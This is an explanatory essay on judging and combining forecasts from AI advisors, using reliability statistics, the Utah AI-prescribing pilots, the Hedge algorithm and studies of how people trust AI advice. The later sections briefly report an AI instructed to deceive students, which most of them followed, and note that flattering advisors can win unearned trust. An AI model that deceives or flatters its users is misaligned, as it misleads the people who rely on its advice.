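Engineers faced this problem long before anyone took advice from AI. Regulators want catastrophic failures in civil airliners to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The requirement is reasonable because even a system that met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

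Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a tester should believe after a clean test, using Bayes' rule. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should expect t more clean hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So 1,000 clean hours give even odds of another 1,000, and only a 10% chance of another 9,000.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures in the testing of one command and control system, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest become increasingly hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a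 new fault, so a developer who retrains an AI advisor after each bad answer can't simply carry over the earlier count of trials without failure.

People who understand how a system works can begin with some confidence in it, so they need fewer trials than if they relied on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini account for this in their formula. In the simplest version, prior evidence counts as b hours of running without a failure before the test begins. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without a failure, the tester should give even odds to another b + t₀ hours without one.

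Suppose an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. She needs prior evidence equivalent to another 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. The test supplies a thousandth of her confidence, and the rest is justified only if that prior evidence is sound.

Littlewood and Strigini think that software engineers can rarely justify confidence that a program will almost never fail. A developer's past successes don't add much. If all n of its earlier products succeeded, and there is no other evidence, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Running two independently written programs side by side helps, but less than it would if they failed independently, because inputs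 that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Engineers also can't build in a margin of safety as they do with a beam, which will hold a light load if it has held a heavy one, because software can handle a thousand difficult cases and fail on an easy one. This is at least as true of a language model, whose answer may change when someone rewords the question.

In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the two note that fast, cheap computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. An AI developer can run a million invented customs disputes overnight, but the clean results are only as reliable as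 the program that grades them.

The original paper also describes a way to avoid needing such a reliable program. British nuclear guidelines of the time never let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety systems had to provide any further protection. The manager can do the same by keeping a month's stock whatever her advisors forecast. If they missed a port closure, she would then lose some sales rather than risk losing the company.

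### The Utah acne pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses a treatment. The pilot is a useful example because the company and the state are granting trust in stages.

The company's account, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. Up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation, though ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial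 Prescriptions* (2026) says a sample is checked weekly. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If a system makes no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its serious error rate at about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. These limits are weak, because a system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would still get through the first 100 patients without incident 90% of the time, and through all 500 about 61% of the time.

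Even these limits may be too low. In the first stage, a dangerous prescription reaches a patient only if both physicians approve it, so the absence of adverse events is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Only the next 400 patients test the AI alone, which gives a limit of 0.75%. The state could also count the first 100 if the company recorded every dangerous prescription that the physicians stopped. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers "approximately 500" further patients, which would lower that stage's limit to 0.6%.

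Like an average score, the agreement target counts every disagreement equally, however serious. A system that disagreed with the physicians about five patients in 100 would pass whether the disagreements were about the strength of a cream or about treating an infection as acne. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases. If none of those cases had contained a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be 0.03%, far lower than anything the pilot can establish. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many of the disagreements were dangerous.

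The third stage will add evidence slowly. Suppose the system treats another 5,000 patients and makes a dangerous choice for five of them. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. The reviews of side effects should catch more, but only when the patient notices a problem and reports it.

### What the short list of drugs adds

If a tester knows only that the first 100 patients were fine, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives just a 20% chance that the next 400 will all be fine too. Hardly anyone would be that worried about acne creams, because doctors already have decades of experience with the only treatments the system can prescribe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, it chooses only from preapproved treatment pathways. It doesn't offer oral drugs or treat severe acne.

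The list therefore rules out some of the worst errors without any trials. Isotretinoin, one of the strongest acne drugs, is taken by mouth and can cause severe birth defects. A system free to prescribe it would need a very long clean record before anyone could trust it to do so safely. With the list in place, people only need to know whether the program that enforces it works, and that program can be short enough to check line by line. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat checks of this kind as evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults.

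Suppose the state is 90% sure that the program enforcing the rule is faultless, and thinks a faulty one would let a forbidden drug through 1% of the time. The chance that the next prescription breaks the rule is then 0.1%, even before any patient has enrolled. With no prior evidence, the state would need to see about 1,000 prescriptions without a violation to reach the same estimate.

The list also limits L, the harm from an error, and so the number of trials needed. A 0.6% chance of a bad rash may be acceptable in return for quick, cheap treatment, but the same chance of a fatal dose would not be. The list limits only the harm from the drugs, though. The system could still mistake another disease for acne and cause harm by delaying its treatment. A physician who reviews the same photographs may make the same mistake.

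A short list also concentrates the evidence on each drug. Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A clean record over all 1,250 would limit the overall rate of serious errors to 0.24%, a tighter limit than the acne pilot can give. But if those patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have only six or seven, and the limit for any one drug would be about 37%. A fault that affected only one blood-pressure medicine could easily go unnoticed. Doctronic's pilot has a different safeguard, since a doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient. Even so, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot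 program in Utah* reports that in the first five months physicians agreed with only 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, though it notes that the sample was small.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla, the acne company, to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service. The manager could similarly ask A's developer to promise to cover losses from A's errors on a few specified decisions. If the developer refused to cover even a small loss on a forecast it called nearly certain, she would have a reason for doubt that didn't show up in A's results on 300 scored questions.

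## Turning records into weights

The manager still has three forecasts of the tariff: 30% from A, 55% from B and 80% from C. So far she has used the advisors' track records to look for the best advisor, but she could also combine the forecasts and use the records to weight them.

The table shows some of her options, using the scores from her first table and the correction for luck. It doesn't account for the later change to B's model.

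| Method | Weights on A, B and C | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best average score | 0%, 0%, 100% | 80% |
| Follow the best score after the correction for luck | 0%, 100%, 0% | 55% |
| Average the best two after that correction | 0%, 50%, 50% | 68% |
| Average all three | 33% each | 55% |
| Weight by 1 ÷ Brier score | 29%, 33%, 38% | 57% |

Filling the warehouse is profitable for her if the probability is above 35%. All five forecasts are above that, so the choice of method doesn't affect this decision, though it would if her threshold were 60%.

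Averaging has one advantage that doesn't depend on the records at all. For any set of forecasts,

Brier score of the average = average Brier score − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

If the tariff comes, A, B and C will score 0.490, 0.203 and 0.040, an average of 0.244. Their averaged forecast of 55% will score 0.203, which is better by 0.042. It will also be better by 0.042 if the tariff doesn't come. So averaging always beats picking an advisor at random, by an amount that depends only on how much the advisors disagree, but it doesn't always beat the best advisor.

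An average also can't be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it, even when the combined evidence justifies a more extreme one. If one advisor has read a minister's speech, another has read a customs notice, and each gives 70% on that evidence alone, someone who had read both might reasonably give more than 70%. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages away from 50%. This adjustment is riskier with AI advisors that have all read the same news.

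### The Hedge algorithm

As outcomes arrive, the manager needs a rule for changing the weights. The best-known one is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. With N advisors, it works like this:

1. Give each advisor a weight of 1/N.
2. On each question, forecast the weighted average of the advisors' probabilities.
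3. When the outcome is known, calculate each advisor's loss, a number from 0 to 1. The Brier score will do.
4. Multiply each advisor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a learning rate that sets how fast the weights change.
5. Divide the weights by their total so that they add up to 1, and go on to the next question.

Here is Hedge on the three questions that A and C both answered, with η set to 1.

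| Question | Weights on A and C | Combined forecast | Outcome | Loss, A | Loss, C | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts rates | 50%, 50% | 83% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.003 | 48%, 52% |
| Strike closes the port | 48%, 52% | 12% | No | 0.040 | 0.003 | 47%, 53% |
| Supplier misses its date | 47%, 53% | 24% | Yes | 0.360 | 0.810 | 58%, 42% |

With the final weights, A and C's combined forecast for the tariff is 51%. If the loss were the negative of the log score, the weights would be 71% and 29%, the same shares of confidence as in Kavaler and Smorodinsky's comparison.

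Hedge comes with a guarantee. If η is well chosen, then after T questions

total loss of the combined forecast ≤ total loss of the best advisor + √(T ln N / 2)

This is true for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the method look bad. The proof tracks the total weight:

1. Start every weight at 1 and skip the rescaling, which doesn't affect the forecasts. The total starts at N. At the end it is at least e^(−η × L), where L is the best advisor's total loss, because that advisor's weight alone is this large.
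2. On each question, the total shrinks. By a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma, the new total is at most the old one times e^(−η × m + η²/8), where m is the weighted average of the advisors' losses.
3. Putting the two together, the sum of all the m's is at most L + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
4. The extra terms are smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and they then add up to √(T ln N / 2).
5. The combined forecast's Brier score is never worse than m, for the same reason that an average beats a random pick.

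With ten advisors, the extra loss is at most about 0.11 per question after 100 questions and 0.03 after 1,000. This guarantee is loose when advisors' scores differ by 0.04. For the Brier score, setting η to 1/2 gives a stronger guarantee that the total extra loss is at most 2 ln N, however many questions there are. For ten advisors that is 4.6, or 0.046 per question after 100 questions and 0.005 after 1,000.

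### What Hedge doesn't guarantee

Hedge is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best advisor, who may be bad. If the best of ten advisors has an average loss of 0.30, Hedge may do no better, although always forecasting 50% would give a loss of 0.25. The manager can guard against this by adding an imaginary advisor that always forecasts 50%, and another that repeats the market price when there is one. Adding an eleventh advisor raises the extra loss allowed by the first guarantee after 100 questions only from 0.107 to 0.109.

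The guarantee also applies only to the total loss, not to the loss on any particular question. Over 1,000 questions with ten advisors, the first guarantee allows an extra loss of about 34, and a single question can contribute at most 1. The combined forecast could therefore be completely wrong about a port closure and thirty other events that the best advisor foresaw without violating the guarantee. If the tariff question is unlike the earlier ones, the weights may be wrong for it.

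The weights can also reflect only known outcomes. If every question takes six months to resolve, the weights will be six months out of date. When a developer replaces a model, the new version should start with a new weight.

Hedge can also react to luck. Suppose two advisors answer the same 100 questions, their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, and one leads by 0.04. With η at 1/2, the leader gets about 7.4 times the other's weight. But by MacKay's test, the standard error of that lead could be as much as 0.02, so two equally good advisors would sometimes be this far apart by chance. The combined forecast would then be close to a single advisor's, and the manager would lose much of the benefit of averaging.

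### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In economics, Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to use the size and correlation of two forecasts' past errors to calculate the best weights for combining them. In practice, a plain average often did better than the calculated weights. Stock and Watson (2004) named this the forecast combination puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*.

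Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. Suppose two advisors forecast the price of the manager's part, and their errors are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best possible weights, 55% and 45%, give a combined error variance of 0.5455, while equal weights give 0.55, so knowing the exact weights would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

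The manager doesn't know the exact weights. If she estimates them from n past questions, random error in the estimates adds roughly 0.5455/n to the variance. She needs about 120 questions before the estimated weights do as well as equal weights. With ten advisors, five of each quality, she has nine weights to estimate instead of one and needs about 1,080 questions.

The result is very different when one advisor is much worse. If the second advisor's error variance is 4, the best weights are 80% and 20%, which give a variance of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than using the first advisor alone. A handful of past questions would be enough to improve on equal weights here. So a record is much more useful for dropping bad advisors than for fine-tuning the weights of good ones.

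Large amounts of data can also make estimated weights worthwhile. Xu and colleagues note that combinations did well in the M4 forecasting competition. The runner-up learned its weights from 100,000 time series. Someone with only a few dozen scored questions can compromise by moving the estimated weights most of the way towards equality, much as shrinkage does with scores.

### Advisors who make the same mistakes

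Averaging works by canceling errors, so it does little when advisors make the same ones. The formula for linked questions also applies to advisors. If each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging N equally accurate advisors is worth averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. For ten advisors with a correlation of 0.6, the result is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.67.

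Measured correlations between AI forecasters can be even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference.

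The paper contrasts the models' average error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, taken from earlier research. This comparison may exaggerate how alike the models are. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, two forecasters who both correctly say 50% before every coin toss have errors with a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. Some of the models' correlation must come from unpredictable outcomes like these. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same events.

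Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty because they have right answers that a model could have known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors. The manager therefore can't assume that models from different companies are independent, or that the problem will go away as models improve.

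Some pairs of models are much less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, this was 46.5% for one pair and 2.1% for another. Part of such a gap can come from the models' accuracy, since two models that are rarely wrong together can't often share a wrong answer.

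Shared errors also make weak advisors more harmful. Suppose the manager already uses one advisor and considers averaging its estimates equally with those of a second. If their errors are independent, the average improves on the first advisor alone as long as the second's error variance is less than three times the first's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, that limit falls to about 1.27 times.

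This may partly explain why a vote can lose to a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favors the single model, because nobody could have known before the test that it was the best, though a manager with good records on each model might have guessed.

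### How many advisors to average

These results suggest using records to choose a small group and then weighting its members equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) tested this strategy in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* by ranking people on a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on a few recent questions, and averaging the answers of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, these averages were accurate across a wide range of conditions. Following the single best person or averaging everyone worked well in some conditions and badly in others. In three further experiments, people disliked averaging a whole crowd but were willing to use a select one.

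The Metaculus tournaments show a similar pattern for AI. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with the Pros. The top bot alone scored −4.51 head-to-head. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and the team of four did best, though the differences among these sizes were well within the noise. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten, then leveled off at around 50 members. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more again did worse than the top ten in the summer, and that all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

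Averaging every bot's forecasts does badly partly because most bots are less accurate than the leaders. It also counts some methods many times, since Metaculus's own bots, which share a prompt, made up more than a third of the spring field.

The two- or three-point difference between the best bot and a small team in the spring could easily be luck. Still, using a small team sacrifices little accuracy if the top bot is the best, and it protects the manager if the top bot was just lucky.

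Metaculus suggests that future teams could include bots with complementary strengths instead of just the highest scorers. The bot nostreambot, which came 11th in the spring, already does something similar with models. It takes the median of several leading models' forecasts, and includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others.

### Cooke's classical model

A user who wants to weight advisors unequally without waiting for outcomes can give them a test. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of this kind for human experts, called the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have used it to estimate risks from nuclear accidents, volcanoes and other hazards.

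Each expert answers two sets of numeric questions. The analyst knows the answers to the first set, the test questions, but the experts don't. The second set contains the questions that the analyst actually needs answered. For every question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. The analyst then calculates weights:

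1. Count how often the true answers fell into each of the four ranges that the three numbers create. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. Calculate the divergence I = Σ s × ln(s/p), where s is the observed share in a range and p is the expected one.
3. Compare 2nI, where n is the number of test questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The resulting p-value is the calibration score. It is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least this much.
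4. Calculate an information score, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. Multiply the two scores to get the weight, and give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

Suppose the manager asks A, B and C how many days ten past shipments took. The information scores in this table are invented.

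| Advisor | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

C's ranges are the narrowest, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C gets almost no weight. The method is designed to penalize overconfidence heavily. It can also penalize bad luck heavily, since A gets more than five times as much weight as B even though their counts of shipments outside the range differ by only two.

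Cooke's weights usually beat equal weights on the test questions, but this is weak evidence because the analyst used the same questions to set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, Clemen (2008) rechecked some past studies by leaving out one test question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others, and scoring the experts' combined answer to the omitted question. He found that Cooke's weights had no clear advantage over equal weights.

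Cooke replied that this check is biased against his method. When the analyst leaves out a question that an expert got badly wrong, that expert's weight goes up, and the combination is then scored on that same question. With only about ten test questions, the effect can be large.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tried a different check in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. For each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about one time in 1,000.

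The advantage of performance weighting depends on the scoring measure, however. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. They scored higher because the measure multiplies calibration by information, and their ranges were much narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could prefer equal weights on the same evidence. Cooke also has an obvious interest in the outcome, though he reports the calibration loss in his own paper.

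AI advisors can answer a thousand test questions in an afternoon, while a volcanologist may have patience for ten, so their weights would depend much less on luck. But an AI may have read the answers in its training data, so the manager would have to test it on unpublished facts, such as her own delivery records. A high score on those would still be only indirect evidence of how well it would advise her about a tariff.

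### How people respond to a record

Good weights help only if people use them. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to learning an AI advisor's accuracy in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Participants earned money for picking the honest contestant from transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and only some participants were told its accuracy.

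The 60% advisor improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew its figure. The 20% advisor reduced accuracy only among people who didn't know its figure. People had expected the weaker AI advisors to be better than they were, so publishing a record mainly protected them from bad advisors. This is also where records are most useful for setting weights.

Most people don't see a published accuracy figure for an advisor and have to judge from experience. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computerized advisors and then chose which one to consult. In one task, people had to say whether historical events happened before or after a given date. One advisor was right 80% of the time and the other 59%. When people learned the correct answers while getting to know the advisors, they later chose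 the better one 67% of the time. When they didn't, they chose it 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

People who aren't told the answers can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them. Agreement is a reasonable clue to accuracy if their errors and the advisor's are independent, because two people who are usually right will usually agree. But the clue is weak, because the participants were right only 59% of the time on their own. The better advisor therefore agreed with them on about 55% of questions and the worse one on about 52%. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in the 15 questions they had with each advisor.

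The clue also misleads people when an advisor agrees too readily. In another version of the task, people who weren't shown the answers chose the more agreeable advisor 63% of the time, although it was slightly less accurate. When answers were shown, that fell to 52%. An AI advisor that flatters its users could win their trust as long as they never check the outcomes.

Conversation makes a bad record easier to overlook. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. The first experiment had 123 participants, who learned the correct answer after each conversation.

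| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Wrong every time | 61% |

The students responded to the record, but most still followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. They had little confidence on the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Across the experiments, people who learned the answers followed helpful advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. People who didn't learn the answers followed helpful advisors 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, so a perfect record gave the helpful advisor no advantage.

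The students could tell that the bad advisor was often wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, though the advisor had been instructed to mislead them. In the fourth experiment, which compared AI with human advisors, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record increased trust in the AI more than in the humans. The participants were students and the model was trying to persuade them, so people may resist an ordinary advisor more or less. But the results suggest that the manager should write down what each advisor said and check it later, because her impression of a conversation is less reliable than a score.

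### How people respond to a panel

Showing people several advisors creates a different problem, because agreement can look more convincing than it should. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person judged 50 cases of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

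Advice from three AIs helped people more than advice from one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people's accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But all the AIs were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

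When the AIs were wrong together, they could mislead people. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when at least two of the three AIs disagreed with them.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a correct answer. With five AIs, a three-to-two split left people no more accurate than before they saw the advice. The manager should therefore check how independent A, B and C are before treating their agreement as strong evidence, and she shouldn't hide an advisor that disagrees.

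She can also avoid the pressure by making her own forecast first and combining it with the others by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two ways of using an AI across ten datasets. In one, people saw the AI's advice and decided whether to follow it. In the other, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer broke any tie. The second method was more accurate. The AI was right 77% of the time, and tiebreakers often sided with it when it was right. People who had already made up their minds seldom changed them. The second method costs more because it needs a second person.

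### How language models respond to records

The manager might let a language model decide how to weigh A, B and C. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models on a simpler version of this task. Each model saw ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, together with the outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. One had been right nine times and the other five. If we know that one is 90% accurate and the other 50%, but not which is which, this record favors the one with nine correct predictions as the more accurate by more than 6,000 to 1.

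Most of the models still preferred the algorithm. In 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, they were significantly more likely to pick the better predictor when it was the algorithm than when it was the human. They showed no such preference when both predictors were called algorithms, so the labels were affecting the choice. Yet when the researchers asked the models how much they trusted each, without showing any record, all eight rated human experts higher.

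Those models date from 2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with versions of GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and the remaining preference for algorithms was small and statistically borderline. A manager using a current model has less reason to worry about this bias, and can still remove it entirely by replacing the advisors' names with letters.

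A model can also neglect its advisors' records when it can read their answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small language models answers from two other AIs, one of which had been right in all five earlier rounds and the other wrong in all five. After training the models on such cases, they reversed the roles, so that the AI with the bad record was right. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was mostly judging the explanations.

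This worked well as long as one of the explanations was right. When both AIs were wrong, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7%, although it could solve 64.9% of the problems after training without any advice.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the task into two steps. The model first received only the history and wrote an assessment of each AI's reliability. It then received the new question and answers, with its assessment in place of the history. Without further training, this raised one model's accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7% when it received the other AIs' answers without their explanations. The manager can likewise set the weights for A, B and C in a spreadsheet before she reads what they say about the tariff.
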